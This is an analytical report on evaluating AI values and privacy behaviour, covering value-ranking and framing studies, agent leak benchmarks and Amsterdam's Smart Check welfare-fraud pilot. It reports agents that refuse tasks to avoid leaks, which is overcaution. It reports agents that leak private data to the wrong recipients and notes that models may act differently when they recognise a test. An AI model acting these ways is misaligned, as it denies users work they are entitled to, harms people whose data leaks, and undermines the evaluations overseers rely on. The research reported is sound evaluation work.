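Suppose a family uses a chatbot to help care for an elderly man. He tells it in confidence that he has stopped taking his heart medicine, and his daughter later asks the chatbot how he is doing. The chatbot cannot fully protect both his privacy and his safety.

To find out how a language model ranks values, a researcher would write many situations in which two values conflict and ask the model to choose between two responses to each. The researcher would also swap the order of the responses, in case the model favours whichever comes first. If the model chose safety over privacy in 80 of 100 cases, and privacy over politeness in 70 of 100, the researcher would rank safety first, privacy second and politeness third.

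This ranking depends on which situations the researcher wrote. A model that reveals that someone missed their heart medicine might not reveal that they missed their vitamins, so a test with more low-stakes cases could rank privacy first for the same model.

### Pushing a model towards one value

Developers often try to strengthen or weaken a single value, for example by making a model more cautious. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured how this changes the model's other values. They used 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory, such as obedience and daring, which he groups under ten general values.

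GPT-4o-mini wrote 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene and each of 56 specific values, it then wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, making 29,568 cases in total. In one scene, a stay-at-home father makes pancakes while his wife rushes to get ready for work. Savouring plenty of maple syrup expresses hedonism, while skipping the coffee he wants in order to feed the children suppresses it.

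The measurement has four steps:

1. The model responds to each action on a five-point scale. The researchers convert the answer to a score between −1 and 1, and reverse its sign if the action goes against the value.
2. They push the model towards or away from one value, for example by adding sample decisions to the prompt, and repeat the test. The average change in that value's score is the gain, which is negative if the push backfires.
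3. For each pair of general values, they calculate the correlation between the changes in the two scores across the test cases.
4. They combine these correlations into a "tax", which is higher when values move together.

For example, suppose there were only three values: security, conformity and stimulation. Changes in security have a correlation of 0.4 with changes in conformity and −0.3 with changes in stimulation, while changes in conformity and stimulation are uncorrelated. The tax for security is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and the taxes for conformity and stimulation are 0.4 and 0.3. The tax for the whole system is √((0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3²) / 3), or about 0.41.

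The published formula also includes each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1, so it cannot give a result below 1. Since the reported taxes lie between about 0.09 and 0.16, Chen and Shen must have left out these self-correlations. If they otherwise followed the formula, a tax of 0.12 across ten values means a typical correlation of only 0.04.

They tested four models and pushed six of the ten general values. These are some of the results:

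| Model and push | Sample decisions in prompt | Gain | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, less power | 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini, less power | 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, less hedonism | 8 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, less hedonism | 8 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, less stimulation | 4 | −0.18 | 0.13 |

The first two rows illustrate Chen and Shen's main finding that similar gains can come with different taxes. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values that moved most with others. But the last three rows have the same tax, even though one push worked very well, one hardly worked and one backfired. Some of the tax may therefore come from ordinary variation in a model's answers, which could be measured by testing an unchanged model twice.

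In one example of an unwelcome side effect, a model at a crowded health fair first offered to guide families to the right services and look after their children. After the researchers pushed it away from power, it let the families manage alone. A test of power alone would count this as a success. The tax might not reveal the problem either, because it treats welcome and unwelcome side effects alike.

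### Which questions call for a value judgement

A dilemma reveals little about values if facts alone settle the answer. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, dealt with this problem when they built Re3Culture, a dataset of judgements by more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They collected questions from chatbot logs and other datasets, and used GPT-5.2 to sort them into four categories. The examples here are invented:

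- **Unclear:** "Should I tell her?"
- **Factual:** "How much notice does my landlord have to give me?"
- **Value already settled:** "Help me refuse politely when my cousin asks for a loan."
- **Value judgement needed:** "Should I lend my cousin the money I saved for my daughter's education?"

They kept only the last category. The model sorted 81 of 100 human-labelled questions correctly. It wrongly discarded 12 of the 55 that needed a value judgement and wrongly kept 7 that did not. Later steps removed more unsuitable questions. For example, participants answered only questions they rated as realistic, important in their culture and likely to get different answers elsewhere.

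Participants also completed a general questionnaire about Schwartz's values. Their answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a specific situation only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This weak result may be partly due to the analysis, in which a language model had to translate the values participants named into Schwartz's terms.

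Priorities also reversed between topics. Conformity had more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but much less on personal life choices (0.12 against 0.36). These results concern people, but they give reason to doubt that one ranking could describe a model's priorities in every use.

Even a clear choice may not reveal the value behind it. Two participants agreed that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore cared about accuracy, while the one from China cared about public safety and social order. A test that recorded only their answers would treat them as having the same priorities. Yao and colleagues therefore asked people to rank the relevant values before answering.

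They also examined an older dataset in which people chose between chatbot answers, often on controversial subjects. Only 11 per cent of the comments explaining these choices mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 56 per cent mentioned helpfulness.

### How wording changes the choice

If a model's choices reflect stable priorities, they should survive a change of wording. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested this with two-option scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They recorded a model's first choice, then reworded the scenario or the options to favour the other one. They used three kinds of frame:

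- **Value:** the new description appeals to a particular value. For instance, a post with a harmful ideology becomes either a danger to people or a contested idea that opens a debate.
- **Time:** the option the model rejected now has immediate consequences, and the one it chose has long-term ones.
- **Vividness:** the rejected option gets more concrete and dramatic wording.

The table shows how often the choice changed. The figures in brackets are for ordinary paraphrases that favoured neither option.

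| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40% (18%) | 36% (21%) | 47% (22%) |
| Time | 30% (23%) | 23% (16%) | 38% (20%) |
| Vividness | 17% (19%) | 9% (11%) | 14% (14%) |

Paraphrasing alone changed between about a tenth and a quarter of the choices, so a ranking based on a single wording is unreliable for these models. Value frames roughly doubled the share of changed choices, while vividness had no more effect than a paraphrase. The three models are small, but GPT-4o-mini and a small Gemini model were also most sensitive to value frames and least sensitive to vividness.

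The frames always pushed against the model's first choice, so the results show how easily wording can move a model away from a decision. Ordinary variation in users' wording would have less effect. Time frames may also change relevant facts. Llama changed 79 per cent of its medical triage choices under this frame, but a doctor should also change the order of treatment on learning that one patient's need is immediate. Hwang and colleagues reply that a model gave the rewritten texts average scores of at least 4.4 out of 5 for preserving the facts. Human ratings broadly agreed with the model's (correlations of 0.62 to 0.81).

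Telling the models to be objective made the problem worse, raising Llama's overall rate of changed choices from 29 to 51 per cent. The researchers reduced the rate to 13 per cent by telling the model to rely on its core values and directly adjusting its internal calculations. This makes the model more consistent but not necessarily better, since it could choose the wrong patient every time.

### Judging who may receive information

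Other tests measure whether a model can tell when information may be shared with a particular recipient. They draw on contextual integrity, under which the same fact can be fine to share with a relative but wrong to share with a manager. In an early test from 2024, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39 per cent of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). Newer tests focus on agents, models that carry out tasks using a person's apps and files.

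Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 tasks in an invented workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a shop. For example, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, but the shopping list also contains personal items. Each task specifies what the agent must share and what it must not. The tasks cover three common mistakes:

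- including private items that sit next to the relevant ones
- sharing everything when the request is vague
- sending something to a person who should not have it

The table shows four of the agents.

| Agent | Shared what was needed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 46% | 15% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44% | 62% | 22% | 80% |
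| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0% | 98% |

The last column matters because an agent can avoid leaks by refusing tasks. One agent leaked in only 18.8 per cent of tasks but refused 41.9 per cent. It leaked in 32 per cent of the tasks it attempted (18.8 / (100 − 41.9)).

Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the tasks, and the average leak rate was 68 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 was both useful and discreet, so usefulness and discretion do not have to conflict here. Goel and Gurevych also tried three simple safeguards, which cut the leak rate among attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the agents more useful.

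Software generated variations on 28 ordinary requests, tried them on other models and kept the ones that led those models to leak. Goel and Gurevych therefore use the leak rates to compare agents with each other, not to forecast leaks in real offices. The comparison could still be somewhat biased against agents that resemble the models used to select the requests.

Their scoring is reliable. Two people who checked a tenth of the benchmark agreed closely with it (a kappa of 0.89), and a grader from another model family gave the same verdict on leaks in 99.8 per cent of cases. But these checks show only that the scorer can find forbidden items in a message, not that users would forbid the same items. Some participants in the survey by Bosri and colleagues thought an employer should learn about criminal records, and people may disagree as much about what a colleague should be allowed to know.

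Tests from autumn 2026 use more complicated situations. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) presents a benchmark of tasks with several steps and a planner that considers information flows before the agent acts. *Loose Lips* (2026) measures leaks between two agents over up to six rounds of conversation, because an agent might withhold information at first and reveal it later.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) also studies conversations between two models. It treats whether the situation calls for the information separately from whether the person asking has a suitable role. In one type of scenario, someone asks for information they could properly receive elsewhere, as when a nurse asks about a patient's illness at a party.

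### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also start from what models say to actual users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended substantially on interpretation, then used a Claude model to name the values in each response. They counted anything that guides a response as a value, including clarity and thoroughness.

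They found 3,307 different values. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in 23 per cent of the conversations and transparency in 17 per cent, but three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time. Many values depended on the task. Healthy boundaries came up especially often in relationship advice, historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events, and human agency in conversations about the ethics of technology.

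To measure these links, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task occurred together with how often they would by chance. For example, if 5 per cent of 10,000 conversations are about history and 2 per cent mention historical accuracy, chance would produce 10 conversations with both. If there were 60, the standardised difference would be (60 − 10) / √(10 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 16, which is far too large to be a coincidence. With ten times as many conversations and the same percentages, it would be about 52. The measure is therefore good at detecting a link but, in a sample this large, a poor guide to its strength.

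This variation doesn't show that Claude's priorities change. Claude has no reason to mention historical accuracy when asked for a recipe, or healthy boundaries when asked about history. To learn which of two values Claude prioritizes, researchers need conversations in which the two conflict. Real conversations of this kind may be rare, and they differ from one another in many other ways. Researchers can construct dilemmas in large numbers and change one detail at a time.

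Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, looked for failures in a single career-advice chatbot run by a European public employment service. From 16,908 sessions in early 2024, they selected 187 in which users had disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness or money problems. From the chatbot's 593 responses in these sessions, they identified nine values and 32 ways the chatbot fell short of them.

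The most common problems, found in 26 per cent of cases, were with attentivity, which means keeping track of what the user has said. For instance, the chatbot suggested teaching to someone who had just said they no longer wanted to teach. It also encouraged users to pursue unlikely careers without mentioning the risks, and recommended that an overweight person become a dietitian.

Few people who write dilemmas would think to test for these failures, because most of the failures involve no conflict between values. A chatbot can remember what a user said without being less truthful, for example. The nine values also don't include fairness or privacy. When the chatbot assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman, the researchers classed this as a lack of prudence. An assessor who used only this list could miss a pattern of sexist advice.

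The researchers judged the harm themselves rather than asking users. They divided the conversations between them and settled doubtful cases by discussion, which reduced the number of recorded problems from 1,034 to 585. The discussion probably removed many mistakes, but the size of the drop also shows how much such judgements depend on who makes them.

### From the test to the deployed system

Forced choices leave out responses that are often best in practice. The chatbot in the family example could encourage the man to call his doctor, or ask if it may tell his daughter. Huang and colleagues found that Claude often reframed the user's concerns when giving relationship advice, which a choice between two options can't record. The usual defence of forced choices is that they make models and wordings easy to compare. Hwang and colleagues also tried a version of medical triage with three patients,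 and time frames still changed 84 per cent of Llama's choices. So their finding isn't just a result of having two options, although choosing among three is still far from a free conversation.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Some tests are easy to recognise. *Loose Lips* uses prompts that describe the interaction as simulated, and Chen and Shen ask the model to suppose it is in a scene. A model could be more careful than usual because it expects to be graded, or less careful because no real person can be hurt.

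Goel and Gurevych reduce this problem by using everyday requests. They also let some agents operate the apps, and these agents leaked as much as before or more. But a model might still notice that the workspace is invented, so comparing its behaviour on similar tasks for real users would be a better check. Even real logs contain tests, because many people who opened the career-advice chatbot were trying to trick it or asking how to make lasagne.

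Scenarios written by models can contain the models' own assumptions. In *Value Alignment Tax*, GPT-4o-mini wrote the scenes, helped to judge drafts of them, and was one of the four models tested. The other judge was a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek was also tested. The two judges gave the chosen method of writing scenes 95 out of 100. The 27 people who rated 54 cases from the finished dataset gave the scenes an average of about 68 out of 100, though their questions differed somewhat from the judges'.

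The lowest human score, 2.97 out of 5, was for neutrality, meaning that a scene does not hint at a right answer. A model may appear to hold a value when it is only following such hints. Chen and Shen used the same scenes before and after each push, so a hint affects both measurements and distorts their estimates of change less than it would distort a ranking.

Models that grade other models raise a similar concern, especially when they come from the same developer. Human reviewers accepted 98.8 per cent of the values that Claude had identified in its own conversations. That is reassuring, but accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently. Crowd workers who labelled texts for the Axies study agreed poorly about fairness and hardly at all about autonomy. A stricter check would be to have several people name the values in a response before they see the model's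 answer.

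## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, from assessment to live pilot

In 2023, Amsterdam used a computer model called Smart Check to choose which real welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city had worked on the model since 2019 and had followed most of the published advice on responsible AI. Smart Check passed the city's main bias test before launch, but in live use it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city abandoned it.

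Outsiders rarely get to examine such a system. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and published their investigation in June 2025. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' account of the method, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, acknowledges that this required some trust. The city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, though the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

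### What the model predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker screens the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The applicant may also have to wait longer for money. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by the Pulitzer Center, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

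The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening. The model estimated whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a broader category than fraud because honest people also make mistakes on forms. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

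Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the facts it uses, so staff could see what had raised an applicant's score. Its training data covered about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so two investigators might have judged the same case differently.

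### The city's values and the people it consulted

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. An algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

The city wrote in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check would serve equal treatment, effectiveness and proportionality. By proportionality it meant investigating fewer people unnecessarily. These values can support each other, because a more accurate model would investigate fewer honest applicants and save money. The city forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

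The city assessed the model's effects on data protection and human rights, among other things. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, it had three objections:

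- Some of the variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The second objection rested on the council's estimate that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the model would have to process the data of 970 honest applicants to look for 30 dishonest ones. A more accurate model would still need everyone's data, so it would not remove this conflict between privacy and effectiveness.

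The developers responded by removing age and several other variables, but they continued the project. The elected city council also had little influence. Its members learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it.

### Bias in the first model

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

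To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. The table, based on figures from Lighthouse Reports, shows how the first model performed on this and three other measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
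|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, rightly or wrongly | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged, among people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Mistakes, among people the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people who did not need investigating, they were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged. The gap looks smaller on the city's measure because it divides by everyone in the group, including those who did need investigating, and they made up a larger share of the non-Dutch group. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating. On the last measure, the model was less fair to Dutch applicants.

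The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Correcting the bias

The developers tried to remove the nationality bias by reweighting, which means making some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups have 50 investigation-worthy cases. They would count the remaining 60 Western cases as 0.83 each and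 the remaining 40 non-Western cases as 1.25 each. The weighted data then show no link between nationality and being investigation-worthy, so a model trained on them is less likely to penalise characteristics that are more common among people with non-Western nationalities.

On the test data, Amsterdam's correction almost eliminated the gaps between Western and non-Western nationalities and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look.

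However, the developers had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and the existing bias against full-time parents grew. The gap in the last measure in the table also widened. These measures generally conflict when groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, but a more accurate model can still improve on several of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in presenting the wider gap as a mathematical certainty.

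Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such biases are harder to detect because smaller groups leave fewer people to compare.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model in a pilot that ended in summer 2023. This time, applicants flagged by the model could be investigated. The city's documents give April as the starting month, while Lighthouse Reports gives June.

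The table shows which group had more wrongful flags at each stage.

| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch (30% more likely) | Men (14% more likely) |
| Corrected model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women (22% more likely) |

The journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than others. The city had not checked for this.

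The model was supposed to flag fewer people and be right more often. The journalists reported that it flagged more people and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing cases that needed investigating. But according to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method in the city's final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and the bias results were inconclusive.

The two accounts may be partly compatible if the city counted false positives as a share of the people flagged. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 people and are wrong about 55, while the model flags 150 and is wrong about 80. The share of mistakes falls from 55 to 53 per cent, but 25 more people face a needless investigation. Since the city's stated aim was to spare people such investigations, the number of people wrongly flagged is the better measure.

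The sources also disagree about whether the model could be compared directly with caseworkers. The MIT Technology Review article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. The Algorithm Register entry may explain the disagreement. It states that an employee checked each application the model flagged before a full investigation began, but already knew the model's verdict. This check gives applicants some protection, but it doesn't show whom caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

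Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and some colleagues wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

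The register now lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases. This description reflects the results of the early tests but not those of the pilot.

### Why the results changed

The increase in flags is the easiest result to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases need investigating will give scores that are too high for a population in which few do. In such training data, a score of 0.56 would mean a 56 per cent chance that an application needs investigating. If only 7 per cent of live applications need investigating and nothing else differs, the same score means a chance of about 9 per cent. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have solved this by raising the threshold.

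The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed. The developers chose the weights to balance past cases, and they could overcorrect if, for instance, the foreign nationals who applied in 2023 had simpler finances than those who applied earlier. To test this, the city could compare the original and corrected models on the pilot applications. If both were biased against Dutch nationals, the reweighting alone could not be the cause. But most of the people whom only the original model would have flagged were never investigated, so investigators would know little about them.

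Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. Women would then be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap of 2.2 percentage points would be smaller than its margin of error of about 3 points. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 per cent, the relative difference would be the same, but the gap would be slightly larger than its margin of error. The 22 per cent figure alone therefore doesn't show that the model was biased against women or that it was fair, and the city had made preventing discrimination a condition for continuing.

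Unreliable labels are a third possible cause. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations can learn the investigators' prejudices. A correction tested against biased labels can also look better than it is. But the labels can't be the whole explanation. In the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, as it would be if it had copied them, but the first model learned from the same investigations and had the opposite bias.

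### What a field pilot can test

A field pilot is a limited trial of a system on real cases in the organisation that would use it. Amsterdam's pilot tested whether the bias correction would hold for new applicants and how many investigations the model would lead to at the chosen threshold. The earlier assessments could only predict both results from past data. For example, a human rights assessment can show whether a city has a plan for detecting bias, but it can't measure bias among people who haven't applied yet.

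Pilots provide strong evidence about external validity, but only for the place and period in which they run. Amsterdam's pilot lasted a few months at most. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, used five years of real decisions, enough to look for changes over time. It also notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still comparatively rare.

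A pilot also needs a comparison. Amsterdam could have assigned applications at random to the model or to caseworkers, and had investigators check flagged cases without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. It could also have checked a random sample of unflagged applications. Without that sample, nobody knows how many problems the screening missed, or whether it missed more in one group than in another.

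A pilot's mistakes harm the people in it. The city had avoided this in its first test, when its investigations had no consequences. If it had repeated that test with the corrected model on new applications in 2023, it could probably have discovered the reversed bias without exposing anyone to a wrongful investigation, but it would have learned less about how staff respond to the model when their decisions have consequences.

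### Whether the process worked

Amsterdam's approach can look like a success because the city set conditions in advance, tested the model on a limited number of people, let outsiders examine it, and stopped when the model did not meet them. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

But bias remained after the city stopped the model, because screening went back to caseworkers, who had their own bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city had corrected the model's bias before the pilot but made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias, though it did plan to look into it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*,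 a 2024 draft letter to the city council, announces a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Because random checks don't depend on anyone's judgement about whom to suspect, they can reveal whether suspicion falls unfairly on some groups.

Critics such as de Zwart and the Participation Council made the more basic objection that the city should not score applicants at all. De Zwart doubted that it is legitimate to judge people by data about past behaviour, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said that questions such as what counts as justified profiling belong to politics and ethics and can't be answered with a checkbox.

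The city judged the pilot on accuracy and bias, so the results could not resolve this objection. If Smart Check had met those criteria, the city would probably have kept using it despite opposition from welfare recipients' representatives. The city stopped because the model failed, so its decision sets no clear rule for a model that passes. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but a later administration could decide otherwise. The Participation Council could not object to such a decision, because the city discontinued it in 2024.

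The wider dispute continued in June 2026, when Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and urged public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). A ban would stop governments from scoring applicants, but would leave open how they should choose whom to investigate instead. In October, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported on an internal analysis by the national benefits agency UWV, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. UWV's board had held the analysis since December, and the social affairs minister asked for a thorough investigation after journalists made it public.

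## How to design a validation across several applications

A field pilot like Amsterdam's shows how one system performs in one place, but a framework meant for hiring, lending and insurance needs evidence from all three. Researchers could collect it by following the steps below. The example is a framework that places privacy opposite explainability, as the circle by Yurrita and colleagues does.

### Turning the framework into claims that can fail

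The statement "privacy and explainability are in tension" can't fail, because someone can always find a system in which the two conflict. A testable claim has to specify where the conflict should occur and how large it should be. The framework makes two claims that need separate tests, and researchers could word them like this:

- **Systems:** In at least three quarters of the systems that accept or refuse applications for jobs, loans or insurance, replacing a brief explanation with a detailed one raises the success rate of membership inference attacks by at least 5 percentage points.
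- **People:** In each of these three domains, people's ratings of the importance of privacy correlate less with their ratings of explainability than with their ratings of security, which is next to privacy in the circle.

Researchers also have to decide what the results should apply to. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) distinguishes fixed factors from random ones, and a study can generalise only across the random ones. Here the three domains are fixed, so researchers could not generalise the results to medical diagnosis. The systems and the people are random, so the results should hold for other hiring tools and other applicants.

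Before collecting data, the researchers should publish which results would count against each claim. If detailed explanations raised the success of attacks by 5 points in only 40 of 100 randomly chosen systems, the first claim would fail. The second claim would fail if the order were reversed in even one domain. An imprecise result would leave a claim undecided and shouldn't count as support.

### Sampling scenarios as well as people

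Researchers often survey hundreds of people but describe only one hiring tool to represent hiring and one loan system to represent lending. Wells and Windschitl argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) that such a study effectively has a sample size of one, however many people take part.

Their example is a group of studies with contradictory results on whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults. A later study used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Witnesses of the same age differed from each other far more than the age groups did, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Each earlier study had shown jurors only one or two witnesses of each age, so it had compared particular individuals rather than age groups.

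Recruiting more participants doesn't help, because a study with a large sample will reliably detect whatever is peculiar to the one loan system. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that if the analysis ignores differences between the materials, the false positive rate can approach 100 per cent as the number of participants grows.

Suppose researchers want to estimate the share of people who would give up some privacy for a detailed explanation of a loan decision. The true share varies between lending scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (0.10). Individual yes-or-no answers have a standard deviation of about 0.50 when opinion is evenly divided. With *k* scenarios and *n* different people in each, the standard error of the average is √(0.01/*k* + 0.25/(*kn*)). The first term reflects the risk of picking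 unusual scenarios, and the second the risk of picking unusual people. Recruiting more people per scenario reduces only the second term, so precision also depends on the number of scenarios.

| Scenarios | People in each | People in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.053 |
| 4 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.050 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.043 |

Eight scenarios with 50 people each give a more precise answer than four with 200 each, and need half as many people. With only four scenarios, even an unlimited number of participants can't bring the error below 0.05.

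The survey of 777 people used one scenario per setting, and a difference between two scenarios had to exceed about 14 points to be significant. If scenarios within a setting also varied by 10 points, as in the calculation, a difference would have to exceed about 31 points before anyone could attribute it to the settings rather than to the particular scenarios. The 36-point gap between hiring and mortgages on fairness and membership privacy would just exceed that threshold. The real variation might be larger or smaller, and a survey with one scenario per setting can't measure it.

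To sample scenarios, researchers need a list of real systems, which they could compile from public algorithm registers, suppliers' catalogues and complaints to regulators. They can group the systems by domain, stakes and explanation method, then draw some at random from each group. If the framework's authors pick the examples themselves, they are likely to think first of systems with an obvious conflict. Examples that seem typical can also mislead, because they may be closer to the ideal of a category than to its average. Wells and Windschitl suggest this may be true of the Rolling Stones in rock and Beethoven in classical music.

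Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten scenarios can be enough if researchers choose them to rule out other explanations and report the result for each. He and his colleagues reanalysed an experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if the person did wrong on purpose. The average effect was clear, but only 11 of the 20 pairs of stories showed a significant effect individually.

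Selecting cases carefully is a good way to find out why a conflict occurs. But only a broad sample can test a claim about frequency, such as one about three quarters of all systems. Researchers should report results for every scenario either way, because an average can hide a few systems with severe leaks among many with none.

### Separating the domain from the information

In the survey of 777 people, the type of sensitive information changed along with the setting, so either could explain a difference in the answers. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing every type of information in every setting. The table shows hypothetical percentages of people who would accept a detailed explanation that might reveal something about a past applicant.

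| | Reveals a criminal record | Reveals depression |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 70% | 50% |
| Lending | 65% | 45% |

A study that tested only criminal records in hiring and depression in lending would find a 25-point gap and might attribute it all to the domain. The full table shows that the domain accounts for 5 of those points and the type of information for 20.

The effect of the information might also depend on the domain. Contextual integrity predicts this, because a norm can allow an employer to learn something that a bank should not. This dependence, called an interaction, is harder to detect than the average effect. With equal numbers of people in each cell, researchers need about four times as many participants to estimate how much the effect differs between two domains as precisely as they can estimate its average across both.

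Crossing more features quickly produces too many combinations. One feature with two versions and three features with four versions each make 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128 scenarios. A simple solution, described in *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, is to show each participant a random selection. For *Privacy as a Planned Behavior* (2021), researchers gave each person eight random scenarios and redrew the set if it didn't include every version of every feature at least once. One person's answers to several scenarios will resemble each other, so the analysis has to account for this, and the formula above no longer applies directly.

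### Choosing participants and checking the questions

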